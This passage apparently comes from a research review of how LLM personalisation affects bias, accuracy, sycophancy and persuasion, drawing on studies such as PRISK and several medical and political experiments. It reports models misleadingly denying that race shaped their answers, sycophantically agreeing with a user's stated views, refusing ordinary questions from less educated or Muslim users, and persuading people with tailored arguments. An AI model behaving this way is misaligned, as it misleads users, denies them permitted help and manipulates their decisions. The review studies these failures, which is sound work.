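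### Stereotyped or generic answers

In Kantharuban and colleagues' tests, white users got universities with much the same racial mix whether or not they mentioned their race. The mix changed noticeably for Black, Hispanic and Asian users when they disclosed theirs. The models' default was therefore close to what they recommended to white users. These results don't show whether white students liked the default or Black students would have preferred the alternative, because the mean racial share measures only who else lives or studies in a place.

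Wang and colleagues call the choice between stereotyped and generic answers a personalisation double bind. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Sukaina Hirji, who describes choices in which every option makes people contribute to their own oppression. A Black user can turn personalisation on and risk stereotyped answers, or turn it off and accept answers designed for somebody else.

The survey asked people how worried they were about each outcome, on a scale from 0 to 10.

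| Group | Worry about generic answers | Worry about stereotyped answers |
|---|---|---|
| Black participants | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| White participants | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Women | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Men | 5.3 | 3.6 |

Black participants and women worried more about both generic answers and stereotyping. The question about generic answers may have exaggerated the racial gap, because participants first read that internet users tend to be Asian or white and that default answers may target this "mainstream user". But the racial gap was larger on the question about stereotyping, which had no such introduction.

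These worries did not show up in the settings people said they would choose. More than half of every group would turn on each of four kinds of personalisation, such as memory. When participants chose from a list of advantages and drawbacks, more of them picked privacy as a concern than stereotyping. A company that looked only at its settings data would conclude that Black and white users felt the same way.

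The field study found plenty of generic answers, like the Italian and Mexican food, but few that varied by race. A Black user of ChatGPT in 2025 was therefore much more likely to get an answer that ignored their background than one that stereotyped it. Users can partly avoid both problems by asking for something specific, such as a recipe from Ethiopia, but Kantharuban and colleagues point out that this extra work falls mainly on people whom the default answers don't suit.

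### Whether users can see or control what happens

After each list of recommendations, Kantharuban and colleagues asked the chatbot, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" The answer was nearly always yes if a Black or Hispanic user had stated their race. If the request contained only an indirect cue, the answer was yes at most 7.7% of the time.

Many of the denials were misleading. When GPT-4o denied that race had influenced its choice of neighbourhoods for Black users, those neighbourhoods were 15.9% Black on average, compared with 12.5% when the request contained no cue. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 11.7% and 7.2%. These averages can't show that any particular denial was false, and some differences were almost zero, such as for the universities GPT-4o mini chose for Black users. But a user who hadn't mentioned race could not rely on the answer, because a language model generates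 it in the same way as any other text, without a record of its reasons to consult.

As a simpler check, Wang and colleagues had people ask their chatbots whether they knew the user's name. Of the ChatGPT users who had supplied a name in their settings, 39% were told that it did not know their name. Of those who had not, 24% were given a name anyway, and 15 of these 36 names were wrong. If a chatbot can't reliably report a name that is in its settings, it is unlikely to report more reliably on how race influences its answers.

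Users can inspect saved memories directly, but in 2025 many didn't know they could. Of the ChatGPT users in the field study, 68% had never heard of the feature, including 55% of those who had memories stored. Memories participants shared with the researchers included health histories, illegal drug use and details about friends and children. After looking at theirs, 23% wanted to edit them for privacy reasons and another 36% said they might.

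At that point, 91% still said they would use memory in future. After seeing the answers to all 13 questions, only 26% wanted to keep personalisation on. The figures for Gemini were 92% and 27%. Wang and colleagues conclude that people learned more from experience than from information. The study may also have made people unusually wary by drawing their attention to what the chatbot knew. Nobody checked whether they changed their settings afterwards. Their concern for privacy also had limits, since an offer of 40 cents raised the share willing to hand over their stored memories from 21% to 44%.

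Written instructions might give users finer control than a switch. The survey asked all 1,200 participants to write an instruction telling a chatbot when to personalise. The most common theme, raised by 22%, was not to personalise answers on work or professional topics, while 9% wanted personalisation only for work. Some instructions were too vague to follow, such as "Personalize where a unique response is required". In *Personalization in Practice*, an earlier version of the paper, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues report that only 14 people mentioned demographics. Participants' instructions also sometimes conflicted with their choices about particular requests, so a chatbot that followed the instructions exactly would still have personalised some answers against their wishes.

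## What user profiles do to the accuracy and range of answers

A model given a user's profile can add irrelevant remarks to an answer, leave out useful options or get a fact wrong, so users who tell a chatbot not to personalise their work questions may be right. A profile can also improve the advice, because some facts about a person bear on the question.

### The same question with four kinds of context

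In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) present a test called PRISK. They ran it on 13 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. Each model answered in four conditions: with no information about the user, with a profile, with memories of past conversations, and with both.

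The profile has ten entries: age, gender, marital status, profession, economic status, education, physical health, mental health, emotional state and a stated preference. The researchers took some profiles from Reddit posts and generated others. The memories are all artificial. The researchers wrote them to touch on a question's subject without helping to answer it, and a program picks the three most similar to the question. For a question about the causes of the French Revolution, one memory is that the user has been to Paris and enjoyed the food.

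PRISK tests for three problems. The first is irrelevant personalisation, which means bringing up the user's details when the question doesn't call for them. Another model, GPT-5.1, rates each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers convert the rating to a scale from 0 to 100. The second is preference narrowing, measured as the share of options useful to a person that the answer includes. The third is sycophantic bias, for which GPT-5.1 rates how balanced an answer remains when the tested model is given the user's opinion. The table gives the averages for all 13 models, and higher scores are better.

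| Measure | No context | Profile | Memory | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant personal remarks | 99.9 | 50.9 | 95.4 | 54.0 |
| Including useful options | 81.3 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 39.6 |
| Staying balanced | 86.9 | 30.9 | 67.3 | 25.3 |

Wang, Wu and colleagues summarise these results as average falls of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7%. These are differences in points between the first and last columns; as shares of the starting scores, the falls are 46%, 51% and 71%. The first figure doesn't mean that 45.9% of answers got worse, since the same average could come from mild problems in nearly every answer or severe ones in about half.

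Some of the first fall was inevitable, because a model can't mention a profile it hasn't seen. The remarks were also often harmless. When a retired police officer asked how GDP differs from GNP, Claude Haiku 4.5 defined both correctly and then compared GDP to crime statistics. The researchers also used questions from standard tests of maths, common sense and general knowledge, which a program can mark without an AI judge. On these, a profile lowered accuracy by 4.3% at most.

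Profiles harmed answers more than memories did on all three measures. Memories alone led to few irrelevant remarks, but they cut the share of useful options from 81.3% to 55.0%.

### How much depends on the AI judge

GPT-5.1 rated the answers and judged which options were useful to whom. Six people checked 102 of its judgments and on average agreed with 84% to 90% of them, depending on the measure. But for two of the measures, they saw the model's score and explanation and only had to say whether these were sound. They might have agreed less if they had scored the answers themselves first. Of the same 34 judgments about useful options, one person agreed with 97% and another with 71%.

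The scores for individual models look unreliable. With both a profile and memories, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6 for avoiding irrelevant remarks in the main results, but 51.0 in a separate check with the same number of memories. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 79.1 in the main results and 20.0 in the check. The questions may have been different, but a developer choosing between these two models on this measure would pick Gemini based on the main results and Claude based on the check. The overall drop in scores is more trustworthy, since all 13 models scored lower on every measure with a profile and memories than with no context.

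### Useful options that some people never see

To measure preference narrowing, Wang, Wu and colleagues combined 100 requests for advice with 50 user profiles. For each request, they pooled the options from every user's answer and merged duplicates, which left about 20. GPT-5.1 then judged which of these would be useful to each user. If 16 options are useful to someone and the answer includes 7 of them, the answer scores 7 ÷ 16, or about 44%.

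A good adviser narrows the options too. Someone who asks about ways to earn extra money may prefer the five best ideas to a list of 16, but an answer with five of the 16 can't score above 31%. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the usefulness of the answers 4.6 on average without context and 4.3 with a profile and memories, although the share of useful options had halved. The shorter lists may have been nearly as useful, or the raters may not have noticed that options were missing.

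Narrowing the range of answers is harder to defend when it follows stereotypes. The researchers examined this for one request, which asked about common kinds of side income and had 42 possible answers. Users aged 22 or under mostly got suggestions such as online surveys, small paid tasks and virtual assistant work, and were less likely to hear about professional work. Women got more suggestions such as selling crafts and freelance photography, and fewer higher-level career options. Users in poor health heard less about consulting and other better-paid work, although many of them could presumably do such work from home.

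These results can't show how common such patterns are. They come from a single request, and the researchers compared list length with the generic answer for only 20 users, 18 of whom got a shorter list. Testing 42 options against even three characteristics means 126 comparisons, about six of which could pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Some differences may also be sensible, since few 18-year-olds could find work as consultants. But a missing option lowered the main score only if GPT-5.1 had judged it useful to that user, so age-appropriate advice shouldn't explain the whole fall from 81.3% to 39.6%.

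### Agreeing with the opinion in the profile

In many of the sycophancy questions, a user asks for an assessment of a philosopher. One user, whose profile described him as a committed pragmatist who finds German idealism deliberately obscure, asked how to evaluate Hegel's place in the history of philosophy. GPT-5.4 told him that Hegel "often seems to turn insight into fog", although he had not asked for arguments in favour of his own view.

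To check that the opinion caused the slant, the researchers reversed the preferences in the profiles, and 94.8% of the answers switched sides. The rest of the profile seems to have mattered less. The researchers took 1,000 requests that had produced a sycophantic answer and tried each with 20 different sets of user information. At least three-quarters of the sets also produced a sycophantic answer for 57.8% of the requests, while a quarter or fewer did so for only 5.5%. This part of PRISK is therefore mainly about stated opinions, not demographic labels. A chatbot that relied on stated opinions might stereotype users less but become more sycophantic.

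PRISK also uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. Without a user profile, Gemini 2.5 Flash sided with the user in 67.5% of cases where the user was clearly at fault, and it did so more often when given a profile.

The balance score may partly reflect something other than sycophancy, because four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored only 49 to 76 with no context, when they had no profile to agree with.

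Wang, Wu and colleagues tried to reduce all three problems by asking models to consider first whether they needed the profile and memories. This removed most of the irrelevant remarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, for example, rose from 21.5 to 81.0. The other two problems improved less, perhaps because it is easier for a model to drop a remark about police work than to detect that it has left out consulting. GPT-5.4-mini's share of useful options rose only from 39.1% to 45.4%, and its balance score rose from 20.3 to 48.0. Without context, these figures were 86.5% and 99.5.

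People seem to be much better than models at deciding when a preference is relevant. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) tested whether models could decide if and how to use a remembered preference, and reported an accuracy gap of 40% to 90% between widely used models and people.

### Accuracy for different users

A profile could lower accuracy equally for everyone or mostly for certain groups. The main studies of this question only tested models older than GPT-5.4, one of the newest in PRISK. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B by putting a short biography of the user before 1,817 multiple-choice questions, some about science and some about common misconceptions. On the misconception questions, all three models gave significantly fewer correct answers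 to users with little education and to non-native speakers of English, with the largest drop for users in both groups. GPT-4's accuracy did not fall significantly on the science questions.

Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of its refusals to less educated users. Claude sometimes withheld answers about nuclear power, anatomy or the September 11 attacks from less educated users from Iran or Russia. A language model wrote most of the biographies, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that these caricature people, which may have exaggerated the results.

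A single word about the user can also change a model's answers. In *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*, Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2025) told models that the user had one of 31 identities, such as "Hindu", "lesbian" or "senior citizen". They measured accuracy on general knowledge, maths and programming questions, and safety as the percentage of harmful requests refused. One model, when told the user was Muslim, refused to solve a school maths problem about the profit from renovating and selling a house, on the grounds that this was illegal and exploitative.

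To compare models, they calculated how far the scores for different identities typically lie from the average:

bias = √(average of [(accuracy − mean accuracy)² + (safety − mean safety)²])

The bias score is zero if every identity gets the same accuracy and safety. Llama 2 70B scored 4.76, Llama 3.1 70B 1.94 and GPT-4o 1.45. Differences of one or two points are fairly small, and some of the variation may be chance. The score also excludes any loss that all users share. If naming an identity lowered accuracy by ten points for every user, the score would still be zero. Mixtral 8x7B had a fairly low score of 1.63, but its accuracy dropped markedly whichever identity it was given.

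The same distinction helps interpret the results of Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025). *The Personalization Trap* tested 15 models' emotional understanding with questions such as what Kevin will feel when he gets an unexpected promotion. The model's memory contained facts about the user, who had nothing to do with the question. Some of these users were rich and well connected, and others faced economic or social barriers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

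| Model | No memory | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6% | 69.9% | 69.5% |

Fang and colleagues emphasise that several of the best models did worse for disadvantaged users. But for Claude and Llama, adding any profile to memory lowered accuracy much more than changing it from advantaged to disadvantaged. Llama 3.2 90B lost 20 points with an advantaged profile and fewer than three more with a disadvantaged one. The test had only 33 questions after the researchers removed nine whose answers might reasonably depend on the user, so each question is worth three points.

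Training and prompting can both reduce the effect. Fang and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on 500 examples in which the better answer was correct and said that the user's background was irrelevant. Its score with a profile rose from 53.3% to 63.7%, and a 5.5-point advantage for privileged users became a 2.3-point disadvantage, but the model became slightly worse at following instructions. When Vijjini and colleagues instructed Llama 3.1 8B not to let identity affect its reasoning or safety, its bias score fell from 3.53 to 1.84, but instructions of this kind often lowered accuracy overall.

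### Answers after a real conversation

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used 8,011 real conversations from PRISM instead of artificial profiles or one-word identities. They added the same question to the end of each conversation and compared the answers by the user's demographic group. The questions covered medical symptoms, legal rights, eligibility for government benefits, politically charged facts and salaries. A doctor confirmed that the medical advice should not depend on who was asking.

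Llama 3 70B's answers to just under half of the medical questions differed between Black and white users at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B were each less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for benefits, although the criteria did not mention gender. Older users were less likely to be told to see a doctor.

The study mostly found small changes in probability, although its title suggests that models often told different users opposite things. With thousands of conversations per question, even a slight shift can be statistically significant. Across all the questions on a subject, the average differences by race and gender were at most about 0.1 in log odds, which would move a 50% chance of "yes" to about 52.5%. The largest average salary gap was just over $400. The researchers also chose the medical and legal questions on which each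 model was least certain, so small effects could change its answers.

The researchers compared answers between groups without marking them as right or wrong, so the results show that answers were inconsistent but not which group got worse information. They also didn't control for the exact topic of each conversation. Topic was generally the best predictor of such differences in the later study of Kimi and other models described above, so what people talked about may matter more here than how they talked.

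### The same patient with a different identity

Medical models usually get the details of a patient's life from the case notes. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the models recommended scans such as CT and MRI more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income ones. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* adds that the models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients.

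*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), which reports an earlier round with 500 cases, shows that the size of these effects varied greatly between decisions. Each effect was measured against the same case without any social details.

| Decision | Models with significant differences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health assessment | 9 of 9 | Up 73.3% for homeless patients (GPT-4o) |
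| Outpatient care or admission | 7 of 9 | Up 13.6% for homeless patients (Phi-3.5-mini) |
| Further tests | 4 of 9 | Up 7.4% for high-income patients (Qwen2 72B) |
| Urgency | 2 of 9 | Up 3.0% for homeless patients (Gemma 2 9B) |

Some of these changes may not be mistakes. A doctor might reasonably admit a homeless patient who would otherwise have nowhere to recover. It is much harder to justify ordering more scans for a rich patient with the same symptoms, or a mental health assessment because a patient is bisexual. Down To Earth's *Health AI tools suggest more tests to high-income individuals* reports that models in the larger study recommended these assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times more often than clinically indicated. According to UCSF, instructing GPT-4o to avoid bias helped in 67% of cases.

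A test of a newer product found no such pattern. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. Race, gender and barriers to care had no detectable effect on how urgently the system told people to seek treatment, although TechBriefly (2026) notes that the results did not rule out clinically important differences. However, the system underestimated the urgency of 52% of true emergencies. In borderline cases, the odds of a changed recommendation were almost 12 times as high (margin of error about 4 to 37) if friends or family had played down the symptoms, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care.

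In *Robust or Suggestible?*, Liu, Zhang and Bala (2025) report large effects of social details on predictions about drug side effects, but their method makes such effects likely. They took 1,000 reports of side effects in cancer patients and asked GPT-4o and a medical version of Llama 3 whether each side effect would happen. The prompt said that, without any information about the patient's background, the answer was "yes". It then added a detail, such as home ownership, and told the model to reconsider "strictly based on the updated context".

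When GPT-4o took the role of a family doctor, it answered correctly 76.3% of the time for homeless patients and 51.8% for homeowners. Every side effect in the data had been reported, so the correct answer was always "yes", and GPT-4o scored higher for homeless patients only because it predicted more side effects for them. The prompt came close to asking the models for a reason to change their answer, and some of the reasons they gave were odd, such as that a retired patient would have less abdominal discomfort because she had fewer work-related stressors. These results show what models associate with retirement or homelessness, but not how often they would use those associations in an ordinary request.

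### Context that improves an answer

Most of these studies could not have found much benefit from knowing the user, because the researchers chose questions where that knowledge shouldn't help. Fang and colleagues removed questions whose answers might depend on the user, and Wang, Wu and colleagues wrote memories that were no use for answering the questions. This isolates harm well, but it leaves out cases where the answer should depend on the user, such as a pregnant woman asking about an acne drug.

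Age is the clearest example of useful context in these tests. In Vijjini and colleagues' study, telling a model that the user was a minor typically made it refuse harmful requests more often. Other identities sometimes increased refusals too, but this isn't always an improvement. For example, the test counts telling a dirty joke as unsafe, which makes sense for a child but would be overprotective for most adults.

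Past conversations may be more helpful than profiles. In PRISK, raters scored the usefulness of answers to factual questions at an average of 3.1 out of 5 without context, 3.4 with a profile and 3.8 with memories. Answers that used only memories also contained few irrelevant remarks. This is surprising because the memories were meant to be unhelpful. However, the ratings may come from only about 50 answers per condition, and the raters were not the users in the profiles, so they had to guess what those users would find useful.

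Information about a user's feelings can help if the user wants support. Wang, Wu and colleagues point out that adapting to someone's emotional state may be welcome in a conversation about mental health but would be out of place in a definition of liquidity. In one of their examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro began such a definition with condolences for the user's grandparent.

Some improvements have no obvious explanation. Naming an identity generally raised GPT-4o's accuracy on general knowledge questions, but every identity lowered GPT-3.5's. GPT-OSS 20B was better at understanding other people's emotions when its memory contained an irrelevant user profile. Whether a user is Hindu or rich has no bearing on chemistry or on someone else's emotions, so these gains were probably a side effect of the longer prompt, and some of the losses may have been too. A developer could not count on the same gains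 in the next model.

In their tests, Vijjini and colleagues attached the same line about the user to every request, much like a saved profile in a chatbot. A system that takes a child's age into account for a question about drugs but not for an arithmetic problem has to decide each time whether age matters. The models in PRISK often made that kind of decision badly.

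## How personalised advice changes people's decisions

Most of the experiments described so far compared a model's answers. To learn how personalisation affects decisions, researchers also have to watch people choose. They can measure whether people like the advice, whether their choices shift towards it, and whether they decide better because of it. A good result on one of these measures doesn't guarantee a good result on the others.

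In Maier and colleagues' lottery experiment, people rated the chatbot's advice far above a stranger's, but it had no detectable effect on what they gave to charity. Luettgau and colleagues (2025, cited in Maier and colleagues) found that people readily followed personal advice from AI but that it did not improve their well-being.

Researchers can measure movement quite precisely if they randomly give people different advice. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 South Korean employees chose investments for a pension after receiving one of two AI-generated recommendations. The share of the advice that people followed is

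difference between the two groups' average choices ÷ difference between the two recommendations

Suppose one group is advised to put 60% of its money in shares and another is advised to put in 40%, and they end up with 52% and 46%. The 6-point gap between the groups is 30% of the 20-point gap between the recommendations, so people followed 30% of the difference in advice. This figure would be the same whichever portfolio suited them better.

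It also matters whether the system personalises its recommendation or only the argument for it. In the lottery experiment, ChatGPT apparently personalised the recommendation. When the researchers asked it directly how to split the £97, it gave everything to charity all 20 times, but the amounts it suggested to participants averaged £36.70, close to the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. Maier and colleagues think it accommodated the user's perspective, which may have left it little to persuade anyone of. Most of the experiments below personalised only the argument.

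### A personal argument for three stocks

In June 2026, ChatGPT introduced a feature that lets users connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories". In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) tested whether such personal details can change a decision when the recommendation and the evidence stay the same.

In one study, 240 Americans with experience of the stock market ranked three drug companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but unnamed, and each came with market data, an argument for investing and an argument against. There was no correct order, and participants' first rankings included all six possible orders. Each participant then discussed the companies with GPT-5.4 for up to ten minutes and ranked them again.

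The AI argued for one of the six rankings throughout the conversation. The researchers rotated through the six, so the AI's ranking did not depend on the participant. For half of the participants, the researchers also gave the AI their age group, gender, ethnicity, education, job, location, income, household and personal values. The AI had to connect every reply to at least one of these facts. For example, it used their income and household to explain what was at stake, and their age to set the time horizon. Separately, the researchers had the AI match its tone to the personality of half of the participants.

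The researchers measured movement by adding up how many places each stock in a person's ranking was from its place in the AI's ranking. If someone ranks the stocks B, A, C and the AI recommends A, B, C, A and B are each one place out, so the distance is 2. The largest possible distance is 4. The table compares the 120 people whose conversations used their personal details with the 120 whose conversations did not.

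| Outcome | Without personal details | With personal details |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Average movement towards the AI's ranking | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Felt influenced by the AI (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |
| Thought the AI's ranking was right (1 to 7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Rated the quality of its responses (1 to 7) | 5.92 | 5.86 |
| Shift in willingness to invest towards the AI's ranking | 27.4 points | 27.6 points |

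Only the differences in the first three rows are statistically significant. Personal details also had no detectable effect on trust in the AI, how likeable or intelligent people found it, or whether they would use it again. Participants noticed the tailoring and felt its influence, but this does not seem to have made them resist it.

Matching the AI's tone to people's personality had a weaker effect. The share who changed their ranking rose from 40.8% to 53.3%, but this increase was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. The tone was harder to notice than the personal details, so a more obvious match might have a larger effect.

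The last row of the table is a reason for caution. It shows how much more people's willingness to invest, rated from 0 to 100, rose for the AI's first choice than for its last. If personal details made the AI's argument much more convincing, this figure should have risen too. Perhaps the details mainly changed how people ranked stocks they considered almost equal. Participants also had no money at stake, and might have been harder to persuade if they were investing their own savings.

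Of the people who got neither kind of personalisation, 26.7% still changed their ranking of the stocks after talking to the AI. The AI had their first ranking and their reasons for it, so its advice was not entirely generic. The study had no group that ranked the stocks twice without a conversation in between, so some of these people may have changed their ranking anyway.

People who initially disagreed most with the AI moved furthest towards it, partly because they had further to go, but they were less likely to think its ranking was right. Beginners and intermediate investors changed their rankings more often than advanced ones (52.0% against 38.6%), but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. There was no clear sign that personal details affected beginners more.

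### Why this shows influence and not better decisions

Because the researchers assigned participants to groups at random, they can be fairly confident that the personal details caused the extra changes. But the AI's ranking wasn't based on what suited each participant. Participants' initial rankings were 2.65 from the AI's on average, about the same as the average distance of 2.67 between two random rankings of three stocks. The AI was equally likely to rank company A first for a cautious retiree and an ambitious 25-year-old, but it gave each of them reasons drawn from their own life.

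If people's first rankings matched their values better than chance, moving towards a ranking chosen by rotation would usually worsen the match, unless they were good at accepting only the arguments that suited them. The conversation could also have helped some people think through the evidence, and some of the extra changes didn't bring people closer to the AI's ranking. Rahman and colleagues did not measure decision quality, so their results can't show how often each of these happened.

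The study also can't show which details mattered, because the AI received demographic facts and values together. An argument about someone's wish for security may have persuaded them while mentioning their age had no effect, or the reverse. People may also have been persuaded simply by hearing about themselves in every reply.

Trust isn't a good substitute for measuring decision quality. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Takayanagi and colleagues in which users put more emotional trust in the version of an AI financial adviser that gave worse advice.

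### Tailored health messages

Researchers can learn more from a change in people's decisions when they have good reason to think that one choice is better, as with giving up smoking. Health researchers were testing tailored materials long before chatbots, mostly leaflets and letters that a computer assembled from people's answers to a questionnaire. *How effective is tailored print communication?* (1999), an early review, found that people remembered tailored materials better, read them more and considered them more relevant. Tailored materials also changed people's behaviour more than similar untailored ones in six of eight comparisons.

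*Does tailoring matter?* (Noar et al., 2007) combined 57 studies of tailored print materials, with 58,454 participants in total. The average correlation between receiving tailored materials and changing behaviour was 0.074. If half of all participants changed their behaviour, a correlation of this size would mean that about 53.7% of those who received tailored materials did so, compared with 46.3% of the others. The effect is small for one person but could be worthwhile for a health service that sends a million letters.

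Krebs and colleagues (2010) later analysed 88 studies of computer-tailored programmes. According to *Addressing Cancer Screening Disparities in Little Haiti, Miami, USA* (2025), they found that 56% of people who received tailored messages had a mammogram at least every two years, compared with 50% of those who did not. Whether the messages came in print, by computer or by automated phone call made no significant difference.

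These programmes could draw on demographics, past behaviour and beliefs, such as how confident a smoker feels about quitting. In Noar and colleagues' review, the size of the effect varied with whether the materials used demographics or behaviour, the number and type of beliefs and other psychological concepts they used, and what the comparison group received. But studies that used demographics may have differed from the others in many ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of a demographic label.

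It is also unclear which beliefs are worth asking about. *Effectiveness of Computer-Tailored Health Communication in Increasing Physical Activity* (2023) counted 22 psychological theories and models behind 24 exercise programmes. Most comparisons showed no significant difference between programmes that used a particular theory and those that didn't.

*Effects of Cultural Tailoring on Persuasion in Cancer Communication* (Huang and Shen, 2016) combined 58 experimental comparisons with 30,006 participants and found that culturally tailored messages were more persuasive, with an average correlation of 0.120. If half of all participants were persuaded, that would mean about 56% of those who saw a tailored message and 44% of those who didn't. Messages with "deep" tailoring, which builds the argument on a group's values, norms and religious beliefs, had a significantly stronger effect than messages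 that used only surface features, such as the group's language, food or cancer statistics.

The result suggests that building a message around values works better than building it around recipes or translations. But these are a group's values, so the result doesn't show whether asking each reader what they value would be better.

The largest benefits come from therapy. Black Health's *Does Culturally Adapted Therapy Work?* summarises a 2016 analysis of 78 studies with 13,998 participants, 95% of whom were not of European American descent. Culturally adapted treatments did better than unadapted versions of the same treatments by a medium amount, conventionally around half a standard deviation. The correlation of 0.074 for print materials converts to only about 0.15 standard deviations. Part of the gap may be because a therapist sees the same person repeatedly and can drop an adaptation that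 doesn't fit, which isn't possible with a leaflet.

### Whether demographics make AI more persuasive

Political advertisers use the term "microtargeting" for tailoring messages to individuals or small groups. Several experiments have tested whether it makes AI more persuasive, and their results seem to conflict.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 people's demographic and political details and had it write each person a message. The experiment included 8,587 people and covered four political issues. The targeted messages were persuasive, but no more so than GPT-4's untargeted ones. One possible reason, according to the University of Oxford (2024), is that models can't reliably reproduce the opinions of finely defined groups. A model that is wrong about what older Black women think, for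 example, will also choose the wrong arguments to persuade them.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, seemed to find the opposite. The 900 participants debated social and political questions with another person or with GPT-4. Some opponents knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. The odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher when they debated GPT-4 with this information than when they debated a person without it.

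That figure combines the effect of personalisation with the effect of debating an AI. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal details separates the two. The original article called this difference significant, but in September 2026 Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* that they had made a calculation error. The details raised the odds by 48.7% (confidence interval −2.9% to +127.6%). With only 150 debates in each condition, the experiment was too small to distinguish a large benefit from none. Human debaters gained no detectable advantage from the same details.

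A much larger experiment suggests that the benefit is small. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, who rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways:

- They put the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it in the prompt.
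- They trained models on earlier conversations that included people's opinions, reasons and nine demographic and political facts.
- They used the same information to train a second model, which picked the most persuasive of several possible replies.

Across all three methods, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points, and none of them added more than 1 point in any study. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points. But techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so a more persuasive conversation could lead to a worse decision.

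*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured donations instead of opinions. Participants in two studies read six short appeals for cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. People or GPT-4.5 wrote the appeals, which were aimed at a general audience, the reader's own demographic group or a mismatched group. The groups combined age, gender, politics and religiosity, so an older, religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal meant for young, secular, left-leaning women.

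The table shows what tailoring added in each experiment compared with generic messages.

| Experiment | Information used | Benefit over generic messages |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographics and politics | None detected |
| Salvi and colleagues, corrected | Demographics and politics | Odds of greater agreement up 48.7%, not significant |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Opinions and reasons, sometimes with demographics and politics | 0.43 points out of 100 |
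| Caffier and colleagues, first study | Demographics, politics and religiosity | None detected |
| Caffier and colleagues, second study | Demographics, politics and religiosity | 13.7% of the bonus per appeal instead of 11.1% |

The last two rows combine appeals written by people and by GPT-4.5. Both studies used the same GPT-4.5 appeals but different human writers. The first study used academically trained writers, who wrote for groups they might not belong to, while the second used ordinary Americans, who wrote for people like themselves and could win a prize. The results may therefore differ because of the new human appeals, or by chance.

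In the second study, readers found GPT-4.5's tailored appeals no more persuasive than its generic ones. The average rating was 4.93 out of 7 for tailored appeals, 4.94 for generic ones and 4.55 for appeals aimed at the wrong group. A chatbot that guesses a user's identity from their hobbies could make this kind of mistake, though it would usually not get every characteristic wrong at once.

The penalty for a mismatch also affects how to read other studies. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) tailored political adverts to personality rather than demographics. People rated matching adverts as more persuasive than mismatched ones, as Rahman and colleagues report. This gap can arise because the match helps, because the mismatch puts people off, or both. Only a comparison with a generic message can separate these explanations. *LLM-Generated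 Ads* (2025) reports that Argyle and colleagues found only modest gains when they compared personalised messages from GPT-3 with a well-written generic one.

In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts accept that better models or prompts might make targeting work, since they tested only one of each. The later study tested 19 models and three methods, and its results make a large effect in political conversations less likely, at least for models up to mid-2025. The question remains open for other subjects. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation.

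Personal details had a much larger effect on the stock rankings than on political opinions. One reason may be that people had formed their views of the three companies minutes earlier, whereas many had held their political views for years. The stock prompt also required the AI to mention the person's life in every reply, while Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to use the information astutely but let it decide how. The political studies also measured opinions on scales, where a small shift in opinion changes the score only slightly. When Rahman and colleagues used a scale to measure willingness to invest, personal details made no detectable difference either.

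### Trials that measure results

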